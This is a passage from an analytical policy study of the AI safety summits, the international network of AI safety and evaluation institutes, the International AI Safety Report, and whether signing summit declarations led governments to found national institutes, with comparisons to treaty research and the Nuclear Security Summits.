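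Governments have given different accounts of who founded the network. On the day of the leaders' meeting, the UK government credited the agreement among ten countries and the EU. Four months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) credited Raimondo's announcement at Seoul. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the founder and November 2024 as the date, although the American institute did not have that name until June 2025. CSIS combined two of these versions, writing that Raimondo launched the network and that the annex was its founding document.

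The list of members is better evidence than any of these accounts. Germany and Italy had adopted the annex but did not join. Kenya, whose membership Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, announced in September 2024, had not adopted it. Adopting the annex was neither required for membership nor enough to guarantee it. Still, nine of the ten members had adopted the text, and the leaders had written of a network "among key partners", which left them room to choose.

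### The first meeting in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the American institute as chair. Members had already agreed on a mission statement, which describes the network as "a forum" for technical experts and sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each of the four plans contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members kept the loose wording of the Seoul annex when they turned it into a programme.

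The members had also not settled how to run the network. NIST's fact sheet for the meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, listed governance, structure and the timing of future meetings as subjects still to be discussed. Shortly before the meeting, CSIS had urged members to agree on specific goals and deadlines, because working together would take staff time and perhaps money from each of them.

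The most concrete announcement was "more than $11 million" for research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning images, sound and text that AI produces. The six pledges total about $11.3 million, counting only one year of the South Korean and Australian money. More than a third of that came from private funders, mainly the Knight Foundation. The United States pledged $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, for work on responsible AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content. South Korea pledged the most, $7.2 million over four years, through the programme of its own institute, which opened a week later.

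None of the pledges was for a joint staff or secretariat. Members paid for their own participation, so the network depended from the start on the national institutes' budgets.

Members also issued a joint statement saying that risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. According to NIST, this approach "builds on commitments" in the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul annex, although the six qualities do not come from the Declaration. This is a rare case of officials citing the Declaration as a basis for later joint work, but it appears in a list with the OECD, the G7 and promises by AI companies.

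The United States also announced a domestic taskforce at the meeting, in which its institute would test models for national security risks with the Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies. As at Bletchley, a government used an international meeting to present its own plans.

### Joint tests

The institutes finished their first joint test in time for the meeting. Staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model answering from a supplied text adds things the text does not contain.

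The testers wanted to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and compare results. They found that small differences in method, and in how they optimised the model, could change the scores. This is useful for a network because two institutes could otherwise disagree about a model's abilities when they had only set up their tests differently. The testers did not intend to measure whether the model was dangerous, and their finding is little evidence either way.

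The exercise closely matched the one Britain and the United States had planned in April, a joint test on a publicly accessible model. Singapore, the third participant, had been Britain's testing partner since November 2023. The three institutes might well have run such a test without a network. The network added a wider audience for the lessons and a plan for a larger exercise before the Paris summit of February 2025.

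By July 2025 members had reached their third exercise, on AI agents. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The Centre for Future Generations had found the office short of safety specialists a year earlier, so it had evidently hired or borrowed some since. In eight months the joint tests had also moved from academic knowledge to a subject much closer to the risks governments had discussed at Bletchley.

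### The new name and the work of 2026

In December 2025 members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed that the group would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members stayed the same. Britain took on the new role of Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", as the trade news service MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

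British officials said the network's new name reflected "evolving priorities" and stressed that public trust would help people adopt AI. The American and British institutes, two of the network's most active members, had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so the old title no longer fit them. The change was mostly relabelling, because the joint tests had always been about measurement methods. But the members also narrowed their stated purpose. The 2024 mission statement began with understanding and reducing the risks of advanced AI, while the 2025 version began with measuring its capabilities.

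The Trump administration kept the United States in the network for its own reasons. NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI took part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would keep advocating for American interests there. Those reasons have little in common with the leaders' aim in the Seoul annex, which was to advance the science of AI safety. The network could survive a change of government in Washington partly because members could justify it in different ways.

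UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that members published after San Diego. Evaluators should know what they are testing for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, include estimates of uncertainty, and test in more than one language, since a model's safeguards may work differently across languages. Most of this is ordinary good research practice, and experts would probably have agreed on it without a network.

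Members and companies could not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real-world harm. They also left open how much evaluators should publish when the details of a test might help someone misuse a model.

In 2026, three national institutes answered some of these questions in their own papers. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive data, such as data on chemical or biological hazards. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision their work should inform, and to begin with light tests. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as people use them, not only the models inside them. The network gave the institutes a common set of questions.

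The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), covers tests in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. It is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models for businesses or governments.

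The guidance sets out the steps of an evaluation in order. Evaluators should first define exactly which ability they want to measure, then choose existing tests that measure it. They should avoid tests on which the best models all score highly, because these no longer distinguish between models, and check whether a model may have seen the questions in training. Next, they decide how to prompt the model. Default settings can hide what a model can do, so evaluators may need to adjust the prompts until it performs at its best, and should record every change. Finally, they should compare the automatic grades with human judgements on a sample of answers.

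Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide that was still a draft. NIST had said in February that the emerging consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft on automated tests, and the July document supports that claim. One member had done much of the thinking, and the others adapted it for a particular audience and approved it. This is also a form of ratification, although the institutes were approving technical guidance rather than a minister's plan.

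The document leaves out the kinds of test that bear most directly on severe risks: adversarial attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Members may cover some of these later, and said after the Seoul meeting that their next guidance would pay particular attention to agents. The network grew out of worries about catastrophic harm, but after 20 months it had started with the easiest kind of test to standardise. Members chose these tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first.

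In 2024, CSIS suggested that the EU's AI Office might draw on the network's work for its codes of practice on the most advanced models. Those codes were due by May 2025, but the network finished its guidance more than a year later. By then the EU's code already existed, and the members refer readers to it in a footnote.

### Sunak's proposal for an expert panel

The international report began as one government's proposal. In the speech of 26 October 2023 in which he announced the institute, Sunak also proposed that a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries attending the summit, publish a report on the state of AI science. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said the idea was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He announced that "the whole international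 community has agreed", that every country had committed to nominate experts, and that Bengio would chair the work.

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention the report or a panel. Its closest passages are about building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and supporting a network of research. Britain recorded the agreement on the report separately, in a statement it issued as chair of the summit. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley Park "have agreed to support the development" of the report as part of their commitment in the Declaration to build a shared understanding of the risks. This is a fair reading of the Declaration, but a country could have kept that commitment by funding research at home instead.

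Sunak made his proposal public only six days before governments released the Declaration, when negotiators were probably close to a final text. That may be why the Declaration doesn't include it. A chair's statement was also more practical, since Britain could write it without asking 28 countries and the EU to approve each word.

Later accounts described the countries' role in increasingly strong terms. On 9 November, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers said that all the countries had "welcomed the UK's initiative", which makes the report a British project with foreign approval. In May 2024, the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* called the report one of the "key commitments" from Bletchley and part of "the landmark Bletchley Declaration". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote that the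 nations at Bletchley had "mandated" the series. A mandate is useful to scientists who want governments to read their work, but the word is too strong, because the countries only agreed to support a report that Britain had proposed and was already commissioning.

### Nominees from thirty countries

On 1 February 2024 Donelan and Bengio presented an Expert Advisory Panel of 32 people, with one representative each for 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. Its members included Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, and Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. China was represented on the panel, though it was never a member of the network.

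Britain drew the panel's member countries from those it had invited to the summit. Participation here also did not follow from the signed text. Only 28 countries had agreed to the Declaration by then, so at least two of the 30 on the panel had not.

The panel's task was also smaller than Sunak had first described. He had spoken of a panel that would publish the report, but Bengio and a group of academics wrote it, and the nominees advised them. Bengio and colleagues say that the independent experts "collectively had full discretion" over the content of the 2026 edition. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that nominated an expert could have its views heard and had some reason to take the report seriously, but it could not veto the content.

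A government that has nominated an expert has more reason to publicise the report. The Australian Department of Industry's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), for example, presents the report to Australian readers. It names the country's representative, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and lists four Australian organisations that contributed.

By 2026 the panel had nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. That was only one country fewer than two years before, after two more summits and several changes of government.

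### The secretariat and the editions

Britain commissioned the report and put the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, as it had committed to do in the institute's founding document of 2 November 2023. The secretariat organises the work, while Bengio and the writers decide what the report contains.

Judging by its staff lists, the report's office is small, but Britain could set it up without waiting for other countries to agree on how to share the cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update from November 2025, lists eight people at the British institute and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. The full edition that followed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists nine at the British institute. The British state also owns the copyright in the November update.

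The report's publication schedule followed the summits. In February 2024 the British government planned two publications, one before the Seoul summit and another to coincide with the summit in France. The first edition appeared in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the second came out early in 2025. Although the original plan covered only these two, Britain continued the series under a new government, and the third edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed to it, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

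### What the summits added to the hosts' resources

| | Network | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Raimondo's plan and the Seoul annex, May 2024 | Sunak's speech, October 2023 |
| From the summit | A shared aim among eleven governments and the EU's involvement at the top level | Promises to nominate experts, including from China |
| From one or two governments | The first meeting and chair (United States), coordination since 2025 (Britain), the basis of the first guidance (United States) | The commission, most of the secretariat, the choice of chair (Britain) |
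| From the signed text | An ambition that members cited when they founded the network | No mention |

A signed text contributed more to the network than to the report. The network's ten members chose to begin their mission statement with the Seoul annex, a common reference that no single government had written. But the annex alone would not have produced a meeting. The American government offered to host one, chose the place and paid for it. It could have done the same without a signed text, starting from the five collaborations it already had.

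Without Seoul, Britain and the United States would probably still have joined their partnerships into some kind of group, because they had said in April 2024 that they wanted links among countries. The group might have formed a year later and with fewer members. South Korea and Australia are the most likely to have been missing at the start, since neither appears among the earlier partners. The summit therefore sped up the network and enlarged it. It built on agreements that were already bringing seven of the members together, but it did more than ratify an existing plan, because nobody had decided on a ten-member network before the talks that led to Seoul.

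The international safety report was a British plan that the other governments approved. Sunak had proposed it before the meeting, and he had already persuaded Bengio to chair it by the time the countries agreed. But their approval helped make the plan work. Britain could have commissioned its own review of the science from Bengio, who already sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and it might have been just as accurate, but other governments would have had less reason to treat a British review as common ground.

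The summit very probably created the report in its international form, with British money and staff. Britain might have gathered nominations by letter or through the United Nations without a summit, but China and the United States probably would not both have agreed so quickly. Sunak also made the proposal specifically for the countries he was about to host. The text of the Declaration contributed almost nothing beyond a phrase that officials could cite afterwards.

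The network now depends less on summits than the report does. It held its San Diego meeting and its 2026 Seoul meeting alongside scientific conferences, and it relies more on a host and willing members than on heads of government. The report's full editions have all appeared around a summit, and its nominees come from the wider group of countries that the summits brought together.

The summits have little permanent organisation. In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues updated their memo on the summit series and found that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. They called for a more durable one. Bengio and two members of the report's secretariat at Mila helped write the memo, so they had a direct interest in the outcome but also knew the problem well. If Britain stopped paying for its part of the report's secretariat, neither declaration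 would oblige another government to take over.

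## Signatories with and without institutes

Nearly all the governments discussed so far ended up with an institute. Looking only at them makes the summits seem more productive than they were, because many other governments agreed to the same texts and founded no institute. The UK government lists 28 countries and the EU as participants in the Bletchley Declaration, and ten of those countries and the EU also adopted the Seoul Declaration. Comparing all 29 can help show whether governments founded institutes because of what they had signed or because of what they already had.

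### The 29 signatories

The comparison depends on judging whether each signatory had an earlier programme and whether it has an institute. An earlier programme is publicly funded work on testing AI systems or making them safer that had begun by 1 November 2023. A general plan to promote AI does not qualify. A signatory has an institute if the government has founded or designated a body for that role and settled its place in the administration. Cases where the evidence fits either answer are marked "doubtful".

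| Signatory | Programme before Bletchley | Adopted Seoul Declaration | Institute by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes: Frontier AI Taskforce | Yes | Yes, November 2023 |
| United States | Yes: NIST's work on AI risk | Yes | Yes, announced November 2023 |
| European Union | Yes: AI Act and testing programme | Yes | Yes, AI Office founded January 2024 |
| Singapore | Yes: Digital Trust Centre | Yes | Yes, designated May 2024 |
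| France | Yes: research programme | Yes | Yes, evaluation centre July 2024, institute January 2025 |
| Canada | Doubtful: general AI strategy since 2017 | Yes | Yes, funded April 2024, opened November 2024 |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes, February 2024 |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Yes, announced May 2024, opened November 2024 |
| Australia | No | Yes | Yes, announced November 2025 |
| Germany | Doubtful: cybersecurity office's work on auditing AI | Yes | Doubtful: decided June 2026 |
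| Italy | No | Yes | Doubtful: a laboratory in a research institute |
| India | No | No | Yes, announced January 2025 |
| Kenya | No | No | Doubtful: network member since 2024 |
| Brazil | No | No | Doubtful: announcement in February 2025 |
| China | Doubtful: security assessments of generative AI | No | Doubtful: association of existing bodies, February 2025 |
| Israel | No | No | Doubtful: one report of a planned institute |
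| Spain | Doubtful: supervisory agency decreed August 2023 | No | No |
| Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | No | No | No |

The ten signatories marked "yes" in the last column match the established institutes listed in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), which also includes Kenya. The entries marked "no" are less certain. Researchers who write about safety institutes seldom study countries that do not claim to have one, so they could easily miss a small testing team inside a ministry in Jakarta or Santiago. Any such mistakes make the countries that signed only at Bletchley look less active than they are.

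The table omits New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024 and has no known institute.

### France, India and Australia

France already had research under way before the Bletchley summit, but took more than a year after it to name a national institute. According to the Centre for Future Generations, France set up a centre for evaluating AI in July 2024. Inria, the national computing research institute, and LNE, the national measurement laboratory, ran the centre, which was to develop new tests and hold regular evaluation campaigns. On 31 January 2025 the government grouped both bodies with its cybersecurity agency and a team of digital regulation specialists as the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI. The government created no new legal entity, so it was mostly renaming and coordinating existing bodies.

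India announced its institute a day earlier, on 30 January. It had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement but had no part in the Seoul leaders' declaration. The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about ₹103 billion that the cabinet approved in March 2024, mainly for computing power, research and start-ups. It works through universities and existing research bodies. India is still not a member of the international network, which has ten members (AISI, 2026).

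France and India both announced their institutes less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, which France hosted and India co-chaired. Britain had announced its institute six days before its own summit, and South Korea made its plan official at the Seoul meeting. India then hosted the following summit, in February 2026, so all four governments that have hosted a summit in the series have an institute. Hosting predicts an institute better than signing a declaration does, though four cases are very few and governments that volunteer to host are probably keener on AI policy than most.

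Australia is the clearest case of a signatory that had no plan for an institute when it signed and later founded one. It adopted both declarations and became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, before it had an institute of its own. The government announced one on 25 November 2025, 18 months after the Seoul Declaration, with A$29.9 million in funding. It was to open within the industry department in early 2026.

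### Germany, Italy and the other doubtful cases

Germany took longer still. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026, more than two years after Seoul, to create an institute to assess AI risks and encourage exchange with other countries (Die Zeit, *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The institute began as a "virtual" body (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). Its first staff and expertise came from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which helps to enforce the AI Act in Germany.

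This nucleus was reportedly already working in early August, and the government formally announced the institute, initially based in Berlin, on 31 August. But in July the government had told parliament it could not yet give details of the permanent legal structure. Outside proposals for the annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million. The case is doubtful mainly because of these open questions, and it could become a clear "yes" within a year.

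Italy has assigned AI governance to existing authorities. The journalist Federica Meta (2026), in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti*, reported that cabinet decrees of June 2026 gave it to AgID, the digital agency, and ACN, the cybersecurity agency. Italy's closest equivalent to a safety institute is the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Turin. In AI4I's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face case confirms that safety and research must advance together* (2026), the lab's director, Nicola Franco, called for research institutions, companies and public authorities to cooperate on AI security. The lab is a research laboratory with an interest in safety, not a government testing body, and Italy has not used it to join the network.

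Lists of institutes often don't show these differences. The encyclopaedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* includes Germany and Italy among the countries whose institutes would form the network that leaders agreed on at Seoul, although neither country had one at the time. Kore and Dhawan, writing after the Paris summit of 2025, named Germany, Brazil and Israel in a "second wave" of institutes. Germany did not decide on its institute until more than a year later, so their list evidently includes plans and proposals. They describe the institute Brazil announced in Paris as one for environmental applications, so it would probably not do the same work as the British or American ones.

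Kenya belongs to the network, but that does not prove it has an institute, since Australia had none in its first year as a member. In February 2025, several Chinese research institutions jointly presented themselves as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, under the name China AI Safety and Development Association. Whether the association counts as an institute depends on how much weight one gives to a shared name and to the government's approval.

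### How the shares change with the coding

Every signatory with a clear earlier programme now has an institute, compared with about a fifth of the others. The difference between the Seoul signatories and the rest is almost as large.

| Coding | Earlier programme | No earlier programme | Adopted Seoul Declaration | Bletchley only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear cases count | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
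| Germany's institute also counts | 5 of 5 (100%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| All doubtful institutes count | 5 of 5 (100%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| EU's AI Office does not count | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Doubtful earlier programmes count | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The gap runs in the same direction in every row, but its size varies. Counting the doubtful institutes more than doubles the share among governments without an earlier programme. The group with earlier programmes is so small that reclassifying the EU's AI Office alone moves the group's share by 20 percentage points. The Centre for Future Generations does not regard the AI Office as a safety institute, which supports reclassifying it.

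The two comparisons also overlap. All five signatories with a clear earlier programme adopted the Seoul Declaration, so comparing all the signatories cannot separate the effect of the programme from that of the declaration. Among the 11 Seoul signatories, all five governments with an earlier programme have an institute, compared with four of the six without such a programme. This difference could easily be due to chance, since five signatories drawn at random from the 11 would all have an institute about 27 per cent of the time.

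Among governments without an earlier programme, four of the six that adopted the Seoul Declaration have an institute, compared with only one of the 18 that did not adopt it. That gap is too large to be chance, but countries did not join the Seoul group at random. The group is the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, all of them rich and most with ambitions in AI. They might have founded institutes at a much higher rate than countries such as Rwanda or the Philippines even if their leaders had signed nothing in May 2024.

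In a statement at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers praised safety institutes. Fifteen of the 18 Bletchley-only countries joined the statement, and one of them, India, clearly has an institute. Brazil, China and Ireland did not join, and none of them clearly has one. If the doubtful cases count, three of the 15 countries that joined have an institute, as do two of the three that did not. These numbers are very small, but there is no sign in them that agreeing to praise safety institutes led a government to found one.

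### The selection argument

Political scientists met the same difficulty in research on treaties. Most states keep most of their treaty promises, even without the threat of punishment, and some scholars took this as evidence that treaties work well. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argued instead that states mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance is weak evidence of an agreement's influence.

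The *depth* of an agreement is how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. Suppose a government would spend £10 million on testing AI without any agreement. If it signs a treaty that requires £10 million, it complies fully, but the treaty has no depth. If the treaty requires £15 million, the depth is £5 million, and the government has something to gain by breaking its promise. Deeper agreements generally offer larger gains from cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. When states comply without enforcement, a likely explanation is that the agreement was shallow.

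Jana von Stein tested a version of this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Beth Simmons had found that members of the International Monetary Fund that accepted an article of its charter promising not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as trade, were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards. Von Stein pointed out that governments tended to accept the article once they already met its conditions and expected to keep meeting them. When she modelled the decision to accept together with the later behaviour, most of the apparent effect of acceptance disappeared. On her account, the article mainly sorted willing governments from unwilling ones. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing countries that had been similar before some of them accepted, and they still found a substantial effect. Results can depend heavily on the method even with decades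 of data on more than 100 countries, and the AI declarations provide only three years of data on 29 signatories.

The Seoul Declaration, which Japan's foreign ministry also published, closely fits the selection argument. Leaders endorsed only efforts already under way, and a regulator counted as much as an institute, so a government could comply by carrying on as before. Italy, with its two agencies, is as compliant as Britain. All 11 signatories therefore count as compliant, whichever bodies are classed as institutes, and the text's depth, meaning how much it required governments to change, is close to zero.

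The dates also fit the view that the Seoul Declaration mostly endorsed existing plans. Five of the 11 signatories had founded or funded their institutes before leaders adopted the text: Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and the EU, though the EU's AI Office received its institute role later. Singapore and South Korea acted during the summit, on plans that officials must have prepared beforehand. The Declaration could have caused a later decision only in France, Australia, Germany and Italy. France already had a programme and Italy has founded no institute, which leaves Australia and Germany, and both acted long after the summit.

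The argument fits the AI declarations less well than the monetary case in one respect. A government that accepted the Fund's article without meaning to comply stood to lose by it, so acceptance was some evidence of a government's intentions. Governments risked nothing by signing the Bletchley Declaration, and those with no plan for an institute signed as readily as Britain did. At Seoul, the host governments' invitations largely determined which countries took part. A country's presence in the leaders' session is therefore better evidence of wealth and alliances than of an intention to found an institute.

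### Deadlines, expectations and domestic supporters

Scholars who think agreements matter have several replies to the selection argument. An agreement can set a deadline that forces ministers to decide. It can also help governments that want to cooperate settle on the same arrangement and know what their partners will do. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found that treaties can also work through domestic politics, by putting a subject on a government's agenda, giving people grounds to sue, and helping campaigners who want the government to act. A treaty could then change policy years after a government signed it without much conviction. A non-binding declaration is unlikely to lead to lawsuits, but it could still put a subject on the agenda and help campaigners.

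None of the leaders at Bletchley or Seoul agreed to a deadline for founding an institute. The meetings themselves served as deadlines, mainly for the governments that hosted or co-chaired them. Australia and Germany had no summit of their own to prepare, and Australia took 18 months to decide while Germany took more than 24. The argument about deadlines therefore supports the influence of the summits, but not of the declarations.

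Expectations about institutes clearly did converge, and Germany is an example. When the government announced its decision, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France, which already had institutes. Pralle and colleagues write that the German institute took inspiration from the British one, and that joint statements with Britain and France point towards membership of the network. Leaders named institutes and the network together at Seoul, so the text there may have strengthened the expectation that a serious partner would have an institute. But the existing institutes could have had the same effect without it.

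Germany is also the best place to look for the influence of campaigners. KIRA, a Berlin group that studies AI risks, registered its campaign with parliament in March 2025. Its entry, *AI Security Institute* (2025), asked for an institute "on the international model". A position paper in the Lobbyregister, parliament's public record of lobbying, argued that Britain had shown the way with an institute that had more than 100 staff and a global reputation. In these passages the campaigners appealed to foreign examples, whereas Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), cited a product of the summits, the International AI Safety Report. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), Krüger, a contributor, said that Germany now needed to turn what the report was already indicating into a national institution.

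Pralle and colleagues go further and write that the decision "implements Germany's commitment" under the Seoul texts. That is too strong, because the leaders had not promised to found anything. But campaigners often make an agreement more influential by treating a vague sentence as a promise. Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group, likewise called on its government in 2025 to deliver on its commitments by creating an institute. The government did so later that year, though no published cabinet record shows whether the argument influenced the decision.

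The Seoul Declaration may have given supporters of a German institute an extra argument, but the timing of Germany's decision suggests that other causes mattered more. Campaigners had been asking for an institute for more than a year without success. According to Wählisch, the issue gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against the country's financial system. The National Security Council made the decision, which suggests that ministers saw the institute mainly as a response to a security threat.

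### Comparison with the Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits are a useful precedent because leaders there also combined non-binding declarations with national plans. President Barack Obama started the series of four meetings, held between 2010 and 2016, to keep terrorists from obtaining nuclear material. At the first, in Washington, 47 countries agreed on a joint communiqué. Many leaders also brought a national pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift", such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs.

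Two American non-profit organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, tracked these pledges. They counted 67 from 30 countries at the 2010 summit and judged that governments had fulfilled about 80 per cent of them by the second summit, in March 2012. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would not have found that rate impressive, because leaders who choose their own pledges usually choose ones that officials can deliver. Some pledges had already been met. Chile, for example, shipped out the last of its highly enriched uranium a few weeks before the first summit.

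Ukraine is harder to explain in this way. The United States had tried for years to persuade it to give up its highly enriched uranium. At the 2010 summit, President Viktor Yanukovych promised to remove all of it before the next one, and the last shipment left days before that meeting. The deal included American help, including a new research facility in Kharkiv, so the summit was not the only cause. But Yanukovych had promised a specific amount by a specific date, and he would soon meet the other leaders again.

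Joint goals for which no single leader was responsible did less well. In 2012 the leaders aimed to bring an amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material into force by 2014, but it did not take effect until May 2016, a few weeks after the last summit. The Bletchley and Seoul texts resemble these joint goals more than they resemble Ukraine's pledge, and they included no date. An institute would have suited a house gift, because outsiders could have checked its budget and opening date at the next meeting. The AI summits had no agreed list of such national pledges, although several governments made announcements of that kind.

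The nuclear meetings also ended, so it is possible to see what happened without them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, found in its 2020 index of nuclear security that improvements had slowed sharply, and attributed this partly to the loss of the summits. Governments may also have finished the easier tasks first, which would have slowed progress anyway. Both explanations are more plausible for shipping uranium than for founding an institute. Australia and Germany decided to found institutes without a summit of their own, after other governments had shown what an institute could do.

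## What became of the national institutes after 2024

An institute can open after a summit and close at the next change of government, so a list of openings does not show that summit declarations seed durable institutions. That claim rests on three premises:

1. A declaration helped to found the institute.
2. The institute lasted.
3. The institute lasted because of the declaration.

The country histories mostly suggest that the declarations did not create the institutes. South Korea comes closest to an exception, but even there the summit mattered more than the declaration's text. A declaration might still protect an institute it did not create. For example, officials whose budget was under threat could remind ministers of what the government had told its allies. Whether the declarations helped the institutes survive therefore still needs testing.

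An institute counts as durable here if it keeps its staff, money and main task after the government that founded it has left office. Only three of the institutes have clearly faced that test. A rival party took power in Britain in July 2024, in the United States in January 2025 and in South Korea in June 2025. Japan and Canada have changed prime ministers but not ruling parties. Singapore and the European Commission have kept the same leaders since they gave their bodies the role of safety institute.

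### The American institute under Trump

The American institute had the hardest test, because Donald Trump had campaigned against the policy behind it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, records that he revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had not provided for the institute, so revoking it did not close the institute. But the administration left the institute out of the Paris summit in February.

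In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of the press release, which gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. The name that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced in June dropped the word "safety", and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) called this a transformation "under the direction of President Trump", but the centre remained part of the agency.

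At an awards ceremony on 27 May, Lutnick had given his reasons for keeping the institute. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said that people wanted "a place to go" to ask whether someone had checked a model, and that the government was not going to regulate. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an American advocacy group, also gave a domestic explanation, crediting support from both parties, industry groups and the public.

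The centre's duties changed more than the draft had suggested. It still tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and helps write guidelines. But it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems and looks for hidden backdoors in them. It must also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, a task that would have been out of place in the institute Harris announced in London. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift across federal policy, from AI safety towards AI security.

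In the autumn of 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The change was essentially one of name, since the duties that NIST lists in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are close to those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

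### Money, directors and publications in 2026

Congress has never given the centre much money. For the 2026 fiscal year it set the same $10 million ceiling as in 2024. The wording, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on its AI research as a whole but allows only "up to" $10 million for the centre.

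The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. That brought its funding for the year to about $15 million, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In a 2026 budget presentation, NIST planned to raise spending on the centre from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, citing the need for American "technological and marketplace dominance".

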